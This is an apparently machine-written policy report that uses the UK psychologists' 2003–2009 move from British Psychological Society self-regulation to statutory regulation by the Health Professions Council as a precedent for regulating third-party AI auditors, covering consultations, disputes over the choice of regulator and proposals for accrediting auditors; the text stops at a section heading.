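# UK psychologists' move from self-regulation to statutory regulation as a precedent for overseeing AI auditors

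## What does it mean to regulate psychologists or AI auditors by statute?

Since 1 July 2009, anyone in the United Kingdom working under the title "clinical psychologist", "educational psychologist" or one of several others has had to be on a register established by law. The Health Professions Council (HPC), a public regulator, took charge of that register. Before then, the psychologists' own society, the British Psychological Society (BPS), kept a voluntary register. The change moved psychology from self-regulation, in which a profession sets and enforces its own standards, to statutory regulation, in which a body created by law does so and can impose binding penalties.

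AI auditors may face the same move. They are outside firms and experts who examine an AI system, or the safety practices of the company that built it, and report what they find. Proposals for overseeing them range from voluntary accreditation to a government-backed body. The psychologists' experience is one example of what moving to statutory regulation involves.

### Three forms of oversight

Four questions tell the forms apart: who sets the standards, who keeps the register, who hears complaints, and who can stop someone practising.

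| | Self-regulation | Government-recognised voluntary register | Statutory regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards? | The profession's own body | The organisation that holds the register, within criteria from a public authority | A regulator created by law |
| Who keeps the register? | The profession's own body | The organisation that holds it | The regulator |
| Who hears complaints? | The profession's own body | The organisation that holds the register | The regulator, with legal powers to obtain evidence |
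| Who can stop someone practising? | Nobody, though employers may refuse to hire | Nobody, though employers may refuse to hire | The regulator can bar a person from a protected title or, in some professions, from certain work |

A profession can do much to regulate itself without a statute. The British Psychological Society's *Application for the Regulation of the Profession of Psychology* (2003) describes the system that psychologists then had. Joining the register took at least six years of university education and training, on courses accredited by the BPS. A complaint went first to a committee of senior psychologists, chaired by the Society's president. If they saw a case to answer, a panel with expertise in the field investigated. The committee could then send the matter to a public hearing, where two non-psychologists and one psychologist decided it. Penalties ranged from a reprimand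 to expulsion, and the BPS had expelled people. The description is no doubt flattering, since the Society wrote it for a regulator it hoped to join, but psychologists did have a working disciplinary system before statutory regulation.

The British Psychological Society (BPS) could not stop an expelled psychologist from seeing clients. Expelled psychologists lost the right to call themselves "chartered". *Registry of Psychologists Raises Their Status in U.K*, published in The Scientist when the register was new, reported that only registered psychologists could use the word. They might also lose a job, because the National Health Service required BPS membership for the vast majority of its psychology posts. The BPS estimated that around 90% of practising clinical psychologists were registered, but only 50–80% of psychologists in several other fields. To find out whether a psychologist was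 registered, a private client had to know that the register existed and think to check it.

Psychologists never had the arrangement in the table's middle column, an accredited voluntary register, because it was introduced after they came under statutory regulation. Under the *Health and Social Care Act 2012*, a public body called the Professional Standards Authority can accredit a voluntary register that meets its criteria. Child psychotherapists have such a register. The Professional Standards Authority's *Accredited Registers* explains that the organisation holding the register investigates complaints about practitioners, while the Authority looks only at how well that organisation does its job. Someone struck off one accredited register cannot simply join another, but they can go on working, because accreditation brings no power to bar anyone.

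Recognition also leaves a gap in how complaints are handled. When the Health Professions Council was considering running voluntary registers of its own, a draft comparison in its paper *The principles for establishing voluntary registers* (2011) noted that even an experienced regulator would lack its statutory powers when handling complaints about people on those registers. It could not demand information or compel witnesses to attend. A practitioner who refused to cooperate might lose their registration, but the regulator could still fail to establish the facts.

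*The regulation of the non-medical healthcare professions* (Department of Health, 2006) defines regulation as statutory when the state bans people from using a professional title, or from doing certain things, unless they are on a register. For psychologists, the government chose to restrict titles rather than activities. *Understanding the regulation of psychologists* (Gledhill, 2023) lists nine protected titles and notes that "psychologist" on its own is not one of them. A clinical psychologist who is struck off must therefore give up that title, but can still offer therapy under an unprotected one. *Healthcare regulation* (UK government, 2022) describes registration as a requirement for practising a regulated profession, which slightly overstates the restriction on psychologists.

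According to the HCPC's *Misuse of title*, it is a criminal offence to use a protected title without registration, or to falsely claim to be registered, if the person intends to deceive. Most people who misuse a title have made a mistake or did not know the law, and the regulator drops the matter once they stop. Those who continue risk prosecution, a substantial fine and a criminal record.

Statute also changes who is in charge. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Health Care and Associated Professions* (2009) records that registered professionals elected some of the HPC's council until the law that brought in psychologists ended those elections. Ministers wanted an appointed council with equal numbers of lay and professional members, because the public might suspect an elected council of favouring the professionals who had voted for it.

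### The two bodies and the sequence of events

The BPS dates from 1901 and has held a royal charter since 1965. It is both a learned society and a professional body. Its objects, as recorded in the Charity Commission's *Governing document The British Psychological Society*, include spreading knowledge of psychology and setting a high standard for members. In 2003 it had 36,477 members, of whom 10,611 were chartered psychologists.

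The HPC began work in 2002 as a single regulator for many professions, including radiographers, dietitians and paramedics. Its job is to protect the public, and it leaves advancing each profession to others. It became the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) in 2012. By January 2023 its register held more than 26,000 practitioner psychologists, the collective name for psychologists in the fields that the 2009 law covers.

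The main events are these:

- **December 1987:** An amendment to its charter allows the BPS to set up a Register of Chartered Psychologists.
- **June 2003:** The BPS applies to the HPC for statutory regulation, after three votes in which members backed the idea by large majorities.
- **March 2005:** The Department of Health publishes its first proposals for regulating applied psychologists by law and consults on them.
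- **21 December 2007 to 22 March 2008:** The UK and Scottish governments consult on a draft Order that would give the task to the HPC. The BPS, by now, wants a separate council for the psychological professions.
- **13 May 2009:** The Queen in Council makes the Order, with the approval of both the UK and Scottish Parliaments.
- **1 July 2009:** The HPC opens its register to psychologists, and the BPS gives up judging whether they are fit to practise.

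The *Health Care and Associated Professions (Miscellaneous Amendments and Practitioner Psychologists) Order 2009* moved practising psychologists on the BPS register straight to the new one, along with members of the Association of Educational Psychologists, so most practitioners did not have to apply again. The Health Professions Council (HPC) decided individually about anyone who was suspended or facing proceedings that could lead to suspension. The Department of Health had counted about 12,800 people on the two lists. More than 15,000 joined the new register in July 2009, according to the HPC's *Annual report and accounts 2009-10*.

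### What a third-party AI auditor does

In AI, the word "audit" covers work ranging from testing a single piece of software to inspecting a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it for the most capable systems. The paper uses "assessment" for any work that measures an AI system or checks a claim about it. An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified party carries out a systematic, evidence-based review of an organisation's records, technology and claims so that other people can rely on the result. The auditor is a third party if it is outside the developer's organisation and free of the developer's interests.

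Suppose a company states that its model will not help with cyberattacks and that thieves could not easily steal the model. The company's staff can test the first claim by trying to get such help from the model, and the second by trying to break in. An auditor may use the same techniques, but Brundage and colleagues recommend that it also choose its own measures rather than only confirm the company's. Under their approach, the auditor would interview staff and see non-public material, such as the inner workings of the model and the minutes of safety decisions. The auditor's report would include a conclusion, the reasoning behind it and the degree of confidence it deserves. Outsiders may get only a shortened version, because some details are commercially sensitive or would be useful to criminals.

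Developers usually know their systems better than outsiders do. But a close-knit team can miss problems in testing that an outsider would notice, and the company doing the testing also wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Those are government bodies, so the example supports outside testing in general more than it supports private auditors. Several of the authors also work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the case for outside testing.

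An audit can still depend heavily on trusting the company. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches best practice in January 2026, when auditors relied heavily on information from the company. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. According to the paper, the top two levels were not yet feasible.

### Whether to audit, and who oversees the auditors

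Debates about AI auditing often conflate two questions: whether developers must submit to an audit, and who ensures that auditors are competent and honest. *Who Audits the Auditors* (2023), a survey of people and organisations in the field, addresses them in separate recommendations. The first is for mandatory independent audits, and the sixth is for a formal system to evaluate and perhaps accredit auditors.

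A government could require developers to commission audits but let them hire anyone, or it could license auditors without requiring developers to use them. Some jurisdictions have started to write audit duties into law, which makes the question of whether to license auditors more pressing, because a compulsory audit by an incompetent auditor costs money and protects nobody. The psychologists' case bears only on the licensing question. The 2009 law settled who could use the protected titles and who would deal with psychologists who fell short, but it did not require anyone to consult a psychologist.

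The four questions have few firm answers for AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues found that standards for working with outside assessors were only beginning to form. Developers usually granted access through one-off contracts, and could influence when an assessment happened, what it covered and whether it was published. AI auditing is fairly close to the category that the Health Professions Council labelled "buyer beware" in its 2011 draft, for occupations with no agreed standards, no agreed entry route and no reliable register.

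Under statutory regulation, a body created by law would set the standards for AI auditors, keep a list of those who met them, investigate complaints and have the power to remove people or firms from the list with legal effect. Brundage and colleagues want something close to this, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Revocation would put an auditor out of business only if the law, or enough customers, required accredited auditors. Similarly, BPS membership mattered a great deal to a psychologist who wanted an NHS post but much less to one in private practice.

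### Why compare the two

People act on the judgements of psychologists and AI auditors without being able to check them. A parent has no good way to tell whether an educational psychologist assessed their child carefully. A hospital that relies on an audit when buying an AI system is in a similar position, and perhaps a worse one. The parent can ask for a second opinion, but a second AI expert may not be able to see the confidential material the first relied on.

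People may also assume that someone is already checking. MORI polled the public about health professionals for the Department of Health's 2006 review and found high satisfaction but little understanding of how regulation worked. Many respondents wrongly believed that professionals already underwent regular checks. An official-looking audit report could easily give people the same false reassurance.

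Other writers have made similar comparisons. A commentary in the Law Gazette observes that society often regulates jobs that involve opaque expertise and are dangerous when done badly, though it is about the people who design AI systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), on turning AI assurance into a profession, cites medicine and law. Farley and Lansang's *AI Auditing* (2025) draws on financial auditing, where the work is most similar to that of AI auditors.

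No published work appears to compare AI auditors with UK psychologists, so the comparison rests on this report's own argument. It is worth trying because psychologists moved from self-regulation to statutory regulation recently and in public. They already had a register and a disciplinary process when they asked for a statute, and they then quarrelled with the government and among themselves over its terms. AI auditors have hardly begun that sort of argument, which doctors and lawyers had generations ago.

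## Why did psychologists ask for a statutory regulator and then reject the one offered?

The British Psychological Society (BPS) wanted statutory regulation because its own register gave it no power over anyone it expelled. In 1997 the MP Kevin McNamara asked the Secretary of State for Health how he planned to control people who went on calling themselves psychologists after the BPS had struck them off. Paul Boateng, a health minister, replied that the government had no plans for statutory registration and that officials would work with the BPS on the existing system (Hansard, 1997).

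The BPS's president explained its reasoning to members in The Psychologist's *President's column, July 2005* (2005). Since 1960, when the BPS formed divisions for psychologists who offered services to the public, it had built up entry requirements, course inspections and disciplinary procedures, all of which depended on psychologists choosing to take part. The president expected a statute to oblige psychologists to register and to make it easier to stop them practising once struck off, but the eventual law did less than this.

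By 2001 the government had changed its mind and announced that it would regulate "applied psychologists", meaning those who offer services to the public rather than only teach or do research. Hansard (2002) shows that the BPS approached the health minister John Hutton in March 2002. The minister and the BPS jointly declared that year that the Health Professions Council (HPC) would be the regulator, according to the Department of Health's *Health Care and Associated Professions (Miscellaneous Amendments) No 2 Order 2008* (2007), the consultation paper that reopened the dispute.

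The president was less warm about this in 2005, writing that the choice of the HPC "was certainly not the Society's". The government had decided against new regulators for single professions, and a minister had told the Society which regulator to join. Both accounts may well be right, in that the Society publicly endorsed a choice that others had made for it.

### The application of June 2003

The British Psychological Society (BPS) applied to the Health Professions Council (HPC) on 4 June 2003. The HPC could not admit a profession by itself, but it could recommend one to the Secretary of State, who would then have to consult and legislate. An applicant had to meet ten criteria, and the BPS addressed each in turn.

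| The occupation must... | The BPS's answer |
|---|---|
| Cover a discrete and fairly uniform area of activity | All practitioners take a common scientific degree, then specialist postgraduate training |
| Apply a defined body of knowledge | Psychology has an extensive literature, and no other unregulated profession shares its knowledge base |
| Practise on evidence of efficacy | Practitioners learn research methods to master's or doctoral level |
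| Have an established professional body covering a significant share of practitioners | The BPS has 36,477 members, of whom 10,611 are chartered |
| Operate a voluntary register | The BPS has run one since its charter changed in 1987, and members have voted for statutory regulation three times by large majorities |
| Have defined routes of entry | Entrants need a degree, normally of three years, and at least three years' postgraduate training; the BPS accredits 396 undergraduate and 108 postgraduate courses |
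| Have independently assessed entry qualifications | Universities award almost all of them, under external examiners and a national quality agency |
| Have standards of conduct, performance and ethics | A code of conduct binds all members |
| Have disciplinary procedures to enforce those standards | Hearings are public, and two-thirds of the Professional Conduct Board come from outside psychology |
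| Require continuing professional development | The BPS is committed to it and has a committee to coordinate it |

Professor Geoff Lindsay presented the BPS's case to the Health Professions Council. The council's minutes (2003) record that the BPS investigated between 80 and 120 complaints a year and that 15–20% of them, or about 12 to 24, went to a full hearing. At the same meeting, the council agreed to recommend applied psychologists for regulation.

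The decision was easy, since the BPS already did nearly everything on the list. But the ten criteria cover only the occupation's readiness, not the regulator's. The Society could meet all ten without anyone having examined how the HPC would assess forensic psychologists' training or investigate complaints about them. Some of this was not yet settled, as the same minutes show the council still approving its rules for investigating and hearing complaints, which were to come into force that July.

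### The reversal in 2005

The Department of Health published its proposals in March 2005 and consulted until June. Of the respondents, 55% opposed the proposals and 45% supported them. The Department's later summary attributes the opposition to doubts about whether the HPC suited practitioners who worked outside health care and whether it had the expertise to regulate a complex and highly qualified profession. The summary does not give the number of responses, and respondents were self-selected, so the figures are a poor guide to what psychologists in general thought. But they did show that the government could no longer count on the profession's consent.

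The BPS was among the opponents. Its president told members that it still welcomed statutory regulation but could not support this way of doing it, and listed 23 objections. A few concerned gaps in coverage, such as the omission of trainees. Most of the rest were about the HPC's background in health, the entry standard, complaints handling, and the future role of the BPS.

Pam Maras, by then president of the BPS, wrote that the HPC had no experience of regulating people outside health settings, while several BPS divisions had very little to do with health. In *President's column, July 2007*, Maras (2007) argued that over half the psychologists who needed regulation worked outside the National Health Service, in places such as businesses, schools and prisons. Her claim fits the membership figures in the 2003 application, where the occupational, educational and forensic divisions had 5,533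 members between them and the clinical division had 4,777. However, psychologists could work in health without working for the NHS. Many counselling psychologists worked only in private practice, with clients whose problems a health regulator would readily recognise.

The Department replied that many members of the HPC's existing professions also worked outside health and social care, and that they had accepted a common set of processes with some rules specific to each profession. It added that the BPS itself insisted that all fields of practitioner psychology come under one regulator. Any regulator covering all of them would have to deal with hospitals, schools, prisons and offices.

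This second reply is a good answer to the complaint about breadth, because a council for psychologists alone would have faced the same variety of workplaces. But it does not show that the regulator had to be the HPC, since a psychology council could also have covered every setting, and its staff would have started out knowing what psychologists do. The Department's argument also depended on keeping the fields together, but the Department was less committed to that than the BPS was. It suggested there might be a case for leaving out psychologists who worked mainly with organisations, and invited views on which fields to exclude.

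### Would standards have fallen?

The most serious charge, and the easiest to check, was that the HPC would lower standards. The president pointed out that the HPC had never regulated a profession whose members needed at least three years of postgraduate training. He thought its standards of proficiency were too general, and it had not promised that existing practitioners entering by the transitional route (grandparenting) would have to match current entry standards. The HPC proposed to have two assessors, or even one, judge applicants trained overseas, which he considered unworkable in so broad a profession. He also objected that it would not require the highest level of English, even though much of psychologists' work is talking to people.

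In October 2007 the HPC's staff proposed a minimum qualification. The Health Professions Council's *Applied Psychologists* (2007) sets it beside the routes that the BPS then approved:

| Field | Minimum route approved by the BPS, September 2007 |
|---|---|
| Clinical | Three-year doctorate |
| Educational | Three-year doctorate; in Scotland, a two-year master's degree and a year of supervised practice |
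| Counselling | Three years of training leading to a doctorate-level award |
| Forensic; health | One-year master's degree, then the second stage of a BPS qualification |
| Occupational | One-year master's degree and two years of supervised practice |
| Sport and exercise | One-year master's degree and two years of supervised work |

Some fields also had an independent route, in which trainees assembled evidence of supervised work for the BPS to assess. The staff proposed a master's degree or equivalent as the single threshold for the whole profession, with further training and experience "as appropriate".

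The proposed threshold was lower than the doctorate already required of clinical psychologists, and of educational psychologists outside Scotland. For forensic, health, occupational and sport psychologists, it matched the academic part of their training, and the wording about further experience could cover the rest. The BPS had told the Department that all its practitioners reached doctoral level, whatever their qualification was called. The Department was not convinced, and noted that some psychologists also disputed this. It suggested that the HPC might set different thresholds for the fields if they did differ.

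The Health Professions Council (HPC) treated its threshold qualification as a minimum. It already approved master's courses in physiotherapy, where the threshold was an honours degree, and every course also had to equip students to meet its standards of proficiency. For psychologists, the HPC's *Standards of proficiency for applied psychologists* (2007) instructed the group writing those standards to start from a draft by the British Psychological Society (BPS), and offered places to the Society and other representative bodies. The group had a lot to settle in its three planned meetings, but the HPC was taking the profession's knowledge into account.

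The BPS wanted the law to hold every new entrant to the level that the profession had reached. The law instead required the HPC to set whatever standard it thought necessary for safe and effective practice, which the Department of Health later contrasted with "professional aspirations". A clinical psychologist could reasonably fear that universities would one day offer shorter and cheaper courses that still met the HPC's standard. Neither the BPS nor the Department produced evidence on whether psychologists with doctorates harmed fewer people or whether a lower threshold would be harmless.

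### Complaints and the Society's own role

The BPS thought it handled complaints more expertly than the HPC. Its president wrote that the HPC's system would require only a single expert opinion, whereas the BPS had found that so broad a profession needed a committee from several backgrounds and sometimes a specialist panel. He considered the HPC's code of conduct weaker on matters such as behaviour between psychologist and client. He also disputed the Department's estimate that a BPS investigation cost £7,000, saying the true figure was £1,800. The lower figure may partly reflect unpaid work, since the BPS relied on more than 800 active members to run its affairs.

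Relying on this kind of expertise made the process less independent. Because senior psychologists screened the complaints, a client whose case did not proceed might suspect them of protecting a fellow professional. The BPS at least partly accepted this concern. In her *President's Column* of November 2007, Maras (2007) reported that the Society had changed its statutes to make the investigating stage more independent. She nevertheless warned that the government's model would probably protect the public less than the voluntary system, "with the exception of it being legally binding". That exception was a very large one, since the Society had originally gone to the government because its own system lacked legal force.

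Maras wrote that the Department had accused the BPS of acting to protect its own interests. She called this nonsense, because the Society had spent years seeking a regulator independent of itself.

This is convincing on discipline, because the BPS had asked to hand over the power to judge its members. It was much less willing to give up control of education. In 2005 its president complained that the HPC would marginalise the professional body, and that nobody had proposed a way to resolve cases where the HPC and the BPS reached different verdicts on a course. The Department refused to write a role for professional bodies into the law. It accepted that a regulator needed their expertise, but thought that prescribing how to obtain it could damage the regulator's impartiality and efficiency. On education, the BPS's interests and its argument about quality supported the same position, so it is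 hard to tell which mattered more.

At a meeting on 18 December 2006, Andy Burnham, a minister at the Department of Health, asked why the BPS had changed its position after years of discussion. According to the Society's note of the meeting, printed in The Psychologist's *Society, February 2007* (2007), the BPS representatives answered that the detail had become clear only in the 2005 consultation and that the HPC had proved inflexible. This answer has some merit, given how unfinished the HPC's procedures were when the Society applied. But the HPC had always been a health regulator, and it was already obvious in 2003, before the consultation, that many psychologists worked outside health.

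### The proposal for a psychology council

After rejecting the HPC, the British Psychological Society (BPS) first asked the government to reconsider a regulator for psychology alone, then proposed a broader one. The BPS's *President's column, January 2006* (2006) reproduces a letter in which the president proposed a "General Psychology Council" to Andrew Foster, the official leading a review of health regulation. The council would have powers similar to the HPC's and would cover psychology and allied professions.

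He argued that such a council could regulate every psychologist who needed it, oversee several professions that shared core principles, and expand later to include related professions and more junior staff, such as assistant psychologists. He added that it would from the start have the support of the people it regulated, and would soon have enough of them to cover its costs. The HPC, by contrast, had tried to harmonise standards across thirteen professions and had ended up with a "lowest common denominator". The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy and the United Kingdom Council for Psychotherapy, two large bodies for talking therapists, backed the plan.

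The case departed somewhat from what the BPS had told the HPC in 2003, when it was applying alone and wrote that no other unregulated profession shared psychology's knowledge base. Counsellors and psychotherapists were unregulated then, yet in 2006 the BPS described them as allies working from the same identifiable body of knowledge. It could fairly say that "allied" does not mean "identical", but its emphasis had shifted from psychology's separateness to its kinship with other professions once it needed partners.

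Foster's review, published in July 2006, went against the proposal. The Department of Health concluded that a regulator of many different professions could give the public the protection it needed, with separate professional bodies providing leadership. It said any new profession should join an existing regulator, "most likely the HPC". Ray Miller, by then the Society's president, saw little sign that anyone had seriously considered its concerns. In *President's column, September 2006*, Miller (2006) told members that they could either accept the HPC or use a further round of consultation to try to change the government's mind.

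The BPS chose to fight, and by the end of the year the plan had been renamed the Psychological Professions Council and was backed by nine organisations, including the BPS. Miller (2006), in *President's column, December 2006*, wrote that the other eight had more than 100,000 members. The nine preferred a separate regulator but also offered their model as a guide to what any regulator of psychological work should do. The BPS bought advertisements in Parliament's house magazine and met members of both Houses and of the Scottish Parliament. Miller (2007), in *President's column, January 2007*, urged psychologists to write to their MPs, having heard that this worked best.

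The meeting with Burnham lasted 35 minutes. Miller (2007) reported in *President's Column, February 2007* that the minister had agreed that parts of the proposal deserved further examination and would not legislate at once. The note of the meeting is less encouraging. According to it, Burnham answered that the important thing was to get the principles right and make regulators transparent and accountable. He added that a forthcoming White Paper, a formal statement of government policy, would effectively close off certain options.

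The UK government's White Paper of February 2007, *Trust, assurance and safety*, assigned psychologists, psychotherapists and counsellors to the HPC and made them the first priority for future regulation. This closed off options including a separate Psychological Professions Council. A month later, the College of Psychoanalysts judged in *State-Regulation* (2007) that a separate council was most unlikely ever to appear. Maras (2007) was angrier, complaining in *President's Column, April 2007* that the government had put "bureaucratic convenience" above effective regulation.

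### Why the Department refused

The Department's stated reason, in December 2007, was that the alternative proposals "failed to meet some of the basic requirements for modern statutory regulation". It did not identify the requirements. During the discussions it had received a suggestion that it publish a synopsis of how it had compared the possible regulators, to give people confidence in the choice. It printed a list of four options (voluntary regulation by the BPS, statutory regulation by the BPS, the HPC, and a separate council) but did not explain how each had fared. Psychologists who suspected that the Department had made its decision before appraising the options had some grounds for it.

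Foster's review offers a better case for refusing psychologists their own council. The UK already had nine regulators for health professions, which together cost £100–120 million a year, mostly paid by practitioners. Annual fees ran from £43 for a nurse to more than £1,000 for a chiropractor, partly because a large regulator can spread its costs over more people. Foster wanted consistent rules across professions and left open a further cut in the number of regulators after 2011. The HPC's minutes from 2003 record that more than a dozen other occupations had indicated that they might apply for regulation, and a council for psychologists would have encouraged some of them to ask for their own.

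The BPS could answer that a council covering 100,000 practitioners would not be small, but most of them were not ready to join. The Department intended to regulate counsellors and psychotherapists only once they had agreed standards of competence and training. At first, a psychology council would probably have had little more than the 12,800 or so psychologists on existing lists to support it, with no guarantee of the larger register its finances depended on.

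### How scandals in medicine shaped the offer

Events that had little to do with psychologists shaped the White Paper. The UK government's *Safeguarding patients* responds to four inquiries into abuse of trust by health professionals, named after the doctors concerned: Shipman, Ayling, Neale, and Kerr and Haslam. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, had murdered many of his patients. The inquiry into his crimes criticised the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, and the government broadened its response to cover every health profession. It announced Foster's review in March 2005 (Hansard, 2005), the same month it published its first proposals for psychologists.

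Ministers concluded that a profession should not control its own regulator, or appear to. Foster's review had suggested replacing some or all of the elected professionals on each council with appointed ones, and invited views on whether professionals should keep a majority. The White Paper went further. According to a summary by the Royal College of Nursing, the nurses' regulator would have a smaller council, more like a company board, with every member appointed and at least as many lay people as professionals.

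The HPC was to change in the same way. Registered professionals elected thirteen of its members, voting on a quarter of the professional seats each year. Under the new arrangements, the Privy Council, through which ministers make formal appointments and orders, would appoint all members, half of them lay and half professional. It already delegated the choice of lay members to an independent Appointments Commission, and it would delegate the choice of professional members too.

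This changed the terms for psychologists. When the BPS applied in 2003, each profession with its own part of the HPC's register had a seat on the council, and its members elected the person who filled it. By the end of 2007 the government was proposing to put psychologists under a council to which they would elect nobody. The reform also weakened the case for a separate council. The BPS had said the great attraction of such a council was that the professions it regulated would have confidence in it. After Shipman, ministers worried more about the confidence of patients, and it was hard to persuade them to accept a regulator that the professions had designed for themselves.

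The BPS was already partly in line with this change. Lay people had a two-thirds majority on its conduct board, a larger share than the White Paper required on regulators' councils. But its representative council had more than 50 people drawn from the Society's own branches and divisions and another 12 elected directly by members. Maras supported the White Paper's principles but opposed applying them to psychology. She also welcomed a remark by the minister then responsible, Lord Hunt, that the professions had to lead the way forward, though this was hard to reconcile with removing their elected representatives.

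The BPS won some concessions in negotiations that continued through 2007. The Psychologist's *Society, February 2008* (2008) lists assurances that the HPC would not interfere with undergraduate courses and that practitioner training would still require a BPS-accredited grounding in psychology. The Department and the BPS also broadly agreed that regulation should cover everyone who needed it and nobody else, and that the move should not weaken public protection or lower training standards. They still disagreed about which titles to protect.

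The government did not change its choice of regulator. The HPC had begun preparing its standards in July 2007, before Parliament had seen any legislation. Maras warned members that the Order would pass without debate and that the consultation was their real chance to influence it. She overstated this, since both Houses and the Scottish Parliament had to approve the Order before it could take effect, but they could only accept or reject it whole. The draft Order, published on 21 December 2007, named the HPC as the regulator.

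## How did the professional bodies divide in the 2008 consultation?

Nearly everyone who answered the consultation agreed that the law should regulate practising psychologists. They disagreed about which body should do it, which fields it should cover and how much say the profession should keep. The consultation ran from 21 December 2007 to 22 March 2008. The UK and Scottish governments held it jointly because the Scottish Parliament had power over health professions that came under regulation after devolution.

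The Department of Health asked 34 questions, 13 of them about psychologists. The rest covered other parts of the draft Order, such as the running of the dentists' and pharmacists' regulators. Some of the 120 responses therefore came from bodies with other concerns, such as the British Dental Association.

### How the government counted the responses

The respondents were self-selected, and nobody tried to make them representative of psychologists. Forty-eight of them were educational psychologists in Scotland who sent identical answers and comments. The Department of Health counted these 48 as a single response in the main text of its consultation report. It also published an annex showing the results counted both ways, and they differ greatly.

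| Proposal | Agreed / disagreed, with the 48 counted as one | Agreed / disagreed, with the 48 counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner psychologists should come under statutory regulation | 89% / 9% | 95% / 4% |
| The Health Professions Council (HPC), the profession and the public should design standards of proficiency together | 75% / 16% | 36% / 60% |
| Practitioners should need three years' undergraduate and three years' postgraduate education, or equivalent | 70% / 23% | 86% / 11% |
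| The HPC should regulate all seven fields | 60% / 31% | 30% / 66% |
| The regulator should decide how to obtain professional expertise when it approves courses | 50% / 32% | 76% / 15% |
| A later Order, not this one, should regulate other people who deliver psychological therapies | 47% / 40% | 23% / 71% |

The percentages are the Department's own and are based on few responses. The remainder in each case were unsure. With the Scottish psychologists counted as one response, 46 responses addressed the principle of statutory regulation. On giving all seven fields to the HPC, 27 of 45 were in favour and 14 were against. Counting the Scottish psychologists separately would have raised the number against to 61, so the government could report majority support for its choice of regulator only because it had counted them as one.

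The 48 identical responses could reasonably be counted as one response or as 48. They all made the same argument, and counting each copy could let an organised campaign swamp everyone else. But each copy came from a professional whom the Order would affect. The consultation paper put the number of Scottish educational psychologists chartered by the British Psychological Society (BPS) at 252, so 48 was not a trivial number.

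The BPS's reply also counted as one, although the Society had more than 45,000 members. Apart from the 48 in Scotland, only 45 people and organisations answered the question on whether to regulate psychologists. In November 2007 the Society's president, Pam Maras, said it was essential for members to respond both individually and through the Society. But in February, according to the president's column in The Psychologist, the Society planned to submit one official response to give the government a clear message, and members could contribute through its boards and committees.

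The results are therefore better evidence of which arguments people made than of how many psychologists held each view. They also cannot show that opinion moved towards the HPC after the 2005 consultation, because the questions and respondents were different. Ministers did not treat the consultation as a vote. Of the 30 responses on whether the HPC's main objective should put more emphasis on protecting the public, 28 were in favour, but the government withdrew the provision because of comments about its wording.

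### Questions that ran two issues together

The most important question was whether all seven fields should come under the HPC and, if not, which should be left out. Respondents who wanted a different body to regulate all seven had no obvious way to answer, because "no" could mean either that the HPC was the wrong regulator or that a particular field needed no regulator. The consultation paper also had no question about which of the possible regulators respondents would choose.

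The Health Professions Council (HPC) and the government recorded the BPS's answer differently. According to the HPC's minutes for 20 February (Health Professions Council, 2008), the BPS was "still of the opinion" that the HPC should regulate all seven fields. The government's report records a reservation and a preference for a separate council. These accounts may be compatible, since the BPS had always insisted that one regulator take every field, and it could have said so while still hoping for a regulator other than the HPC.

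The question about other therapists had a similar fault. It combined leaving them out of this Order with regulating them in a later one, so people who thought counsellors needed no regulation and people who wanted them regulated immediately would both have disagreed. The BPS was in the second group. It wanted everyone who delivered psychological therapies to be regulated at the same time, to close loopholes. The 40% who disagreed were therefore not all opposed to regulating therapists.

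The 48 educational psychologists from Scotland rejected the idea that the HPC should design standards in partnership with the profession, yet agreed that a regulator should decide for itself how to obtain professional expertise. The government noted that some individuals who had reservations about partnership doubted that the HPC was the right body. The Scottish psychologists may have shared that doubt, which would explain why they objected to the HPC's role but not to a regulator having discretion.

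### The BPS and the charge of self-interest

The British Psychological Society (BPS) summarised its position for members in *Society, June 2008*. Most of its objections were to the government's plan to protect seven specialist titles rather than the single title "psychologist". It also wanted trainees on the register, because they often worked directly with clients and could harm them. It noted that the regulators of doctors and opticians had a provisional category for people in training. The BPS opposed leaving out occupational psychologists, arguing that psychology was one discipline with many specialisms.

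One weak complaint in the summary was the BPS's objection that managers of psychologists would have to register, although many were not psychologists. The consultation paper had limited that requirement to managers who had been practitioners themselves and whose jobs still required a practitioner's competence.

The summary contained no request for a different regulator. The BPS may have decided that it had lost that argument, and its staff were already planning for the HPC to take over. Eight days before the consultation opened, the HPC's chief executive told his council that the two organisations' executives had held "constructive meetings" about opening the psychologists' part of the register (Health Professions Council, 2007).

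The BPS accepted that a regulator must be independent and have the final decision on approving courses, but it wanted a clear, agreed system of guidance on how the regulator would consult the profession about them. The government wanted the regulator to decide for itself how to consult. Half of the responses supported the government, about a third did not, and the rest were unsure. This was one of the points on which statutory regulation had more support than the government's version of it.

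The BPS stood to lose considerable authority. Campbell (2008), in *Society, November 2008*, listed the functions it had carried out as the profession's regulator since 1988: discipline, examinations, continuing professional development, accreditation of courses, and acting as the competent authority. The BPS would keep its journals, conferences and learned-society work, and could still award chartered status. In the February column, the president had presented the loss of fitness-to-practise work as an opportunity to concentrate on spreading psychological knowledge.

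The BPS could also lose fee income. A practising member paid it £130 a year (£105 for membership and £25 for a practising certificate), while the HPC charged £72. In the lower of its two cost estimates, the Department of Health assumed the HPC's fee would replace the BPS's, saving the 11,500 psychologists on the Society's register a combined £667,000 a year. They would save this only if they gave up their BPS membership. If all of them had left, the Society would have lost about £1.5 million a year in fees.

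In the short run, the change brought applicants to the BPS. Chartered psychologists in the seven fields would move to the new register automatically, while others would have to apply through grandparenting, which the government estimated would cost them £400 each. In December 2007 the BPS's president wrote to graduate, chartered and recently lapsed members about becoming chartered before the change. Over a thousand had replied by February, and the BPS received 1,300 applications for chartered status in the first three months of 2008.

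In November 2007 Maras said the Department of Health had accused the BPS of protecting itself, and she rejected the accusation. It does not appear in the consultation paper's chapter on psychologists.

Several of the BPS's answers to the consultation support her. It wanted the HPC to register trainees and more kinds of psychologist, which would have put more people under a disciplinary system that the BPS did not run. The charge fits better with its objection that the draft Order left the details to talks between the HPC, the BPS and "another body – a trade union". Its main grievance was that the government had supplied no principles to guide the talks, but the wording suggests that it also disliked sharing them with the union.

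### The Association of Educational Psychologists

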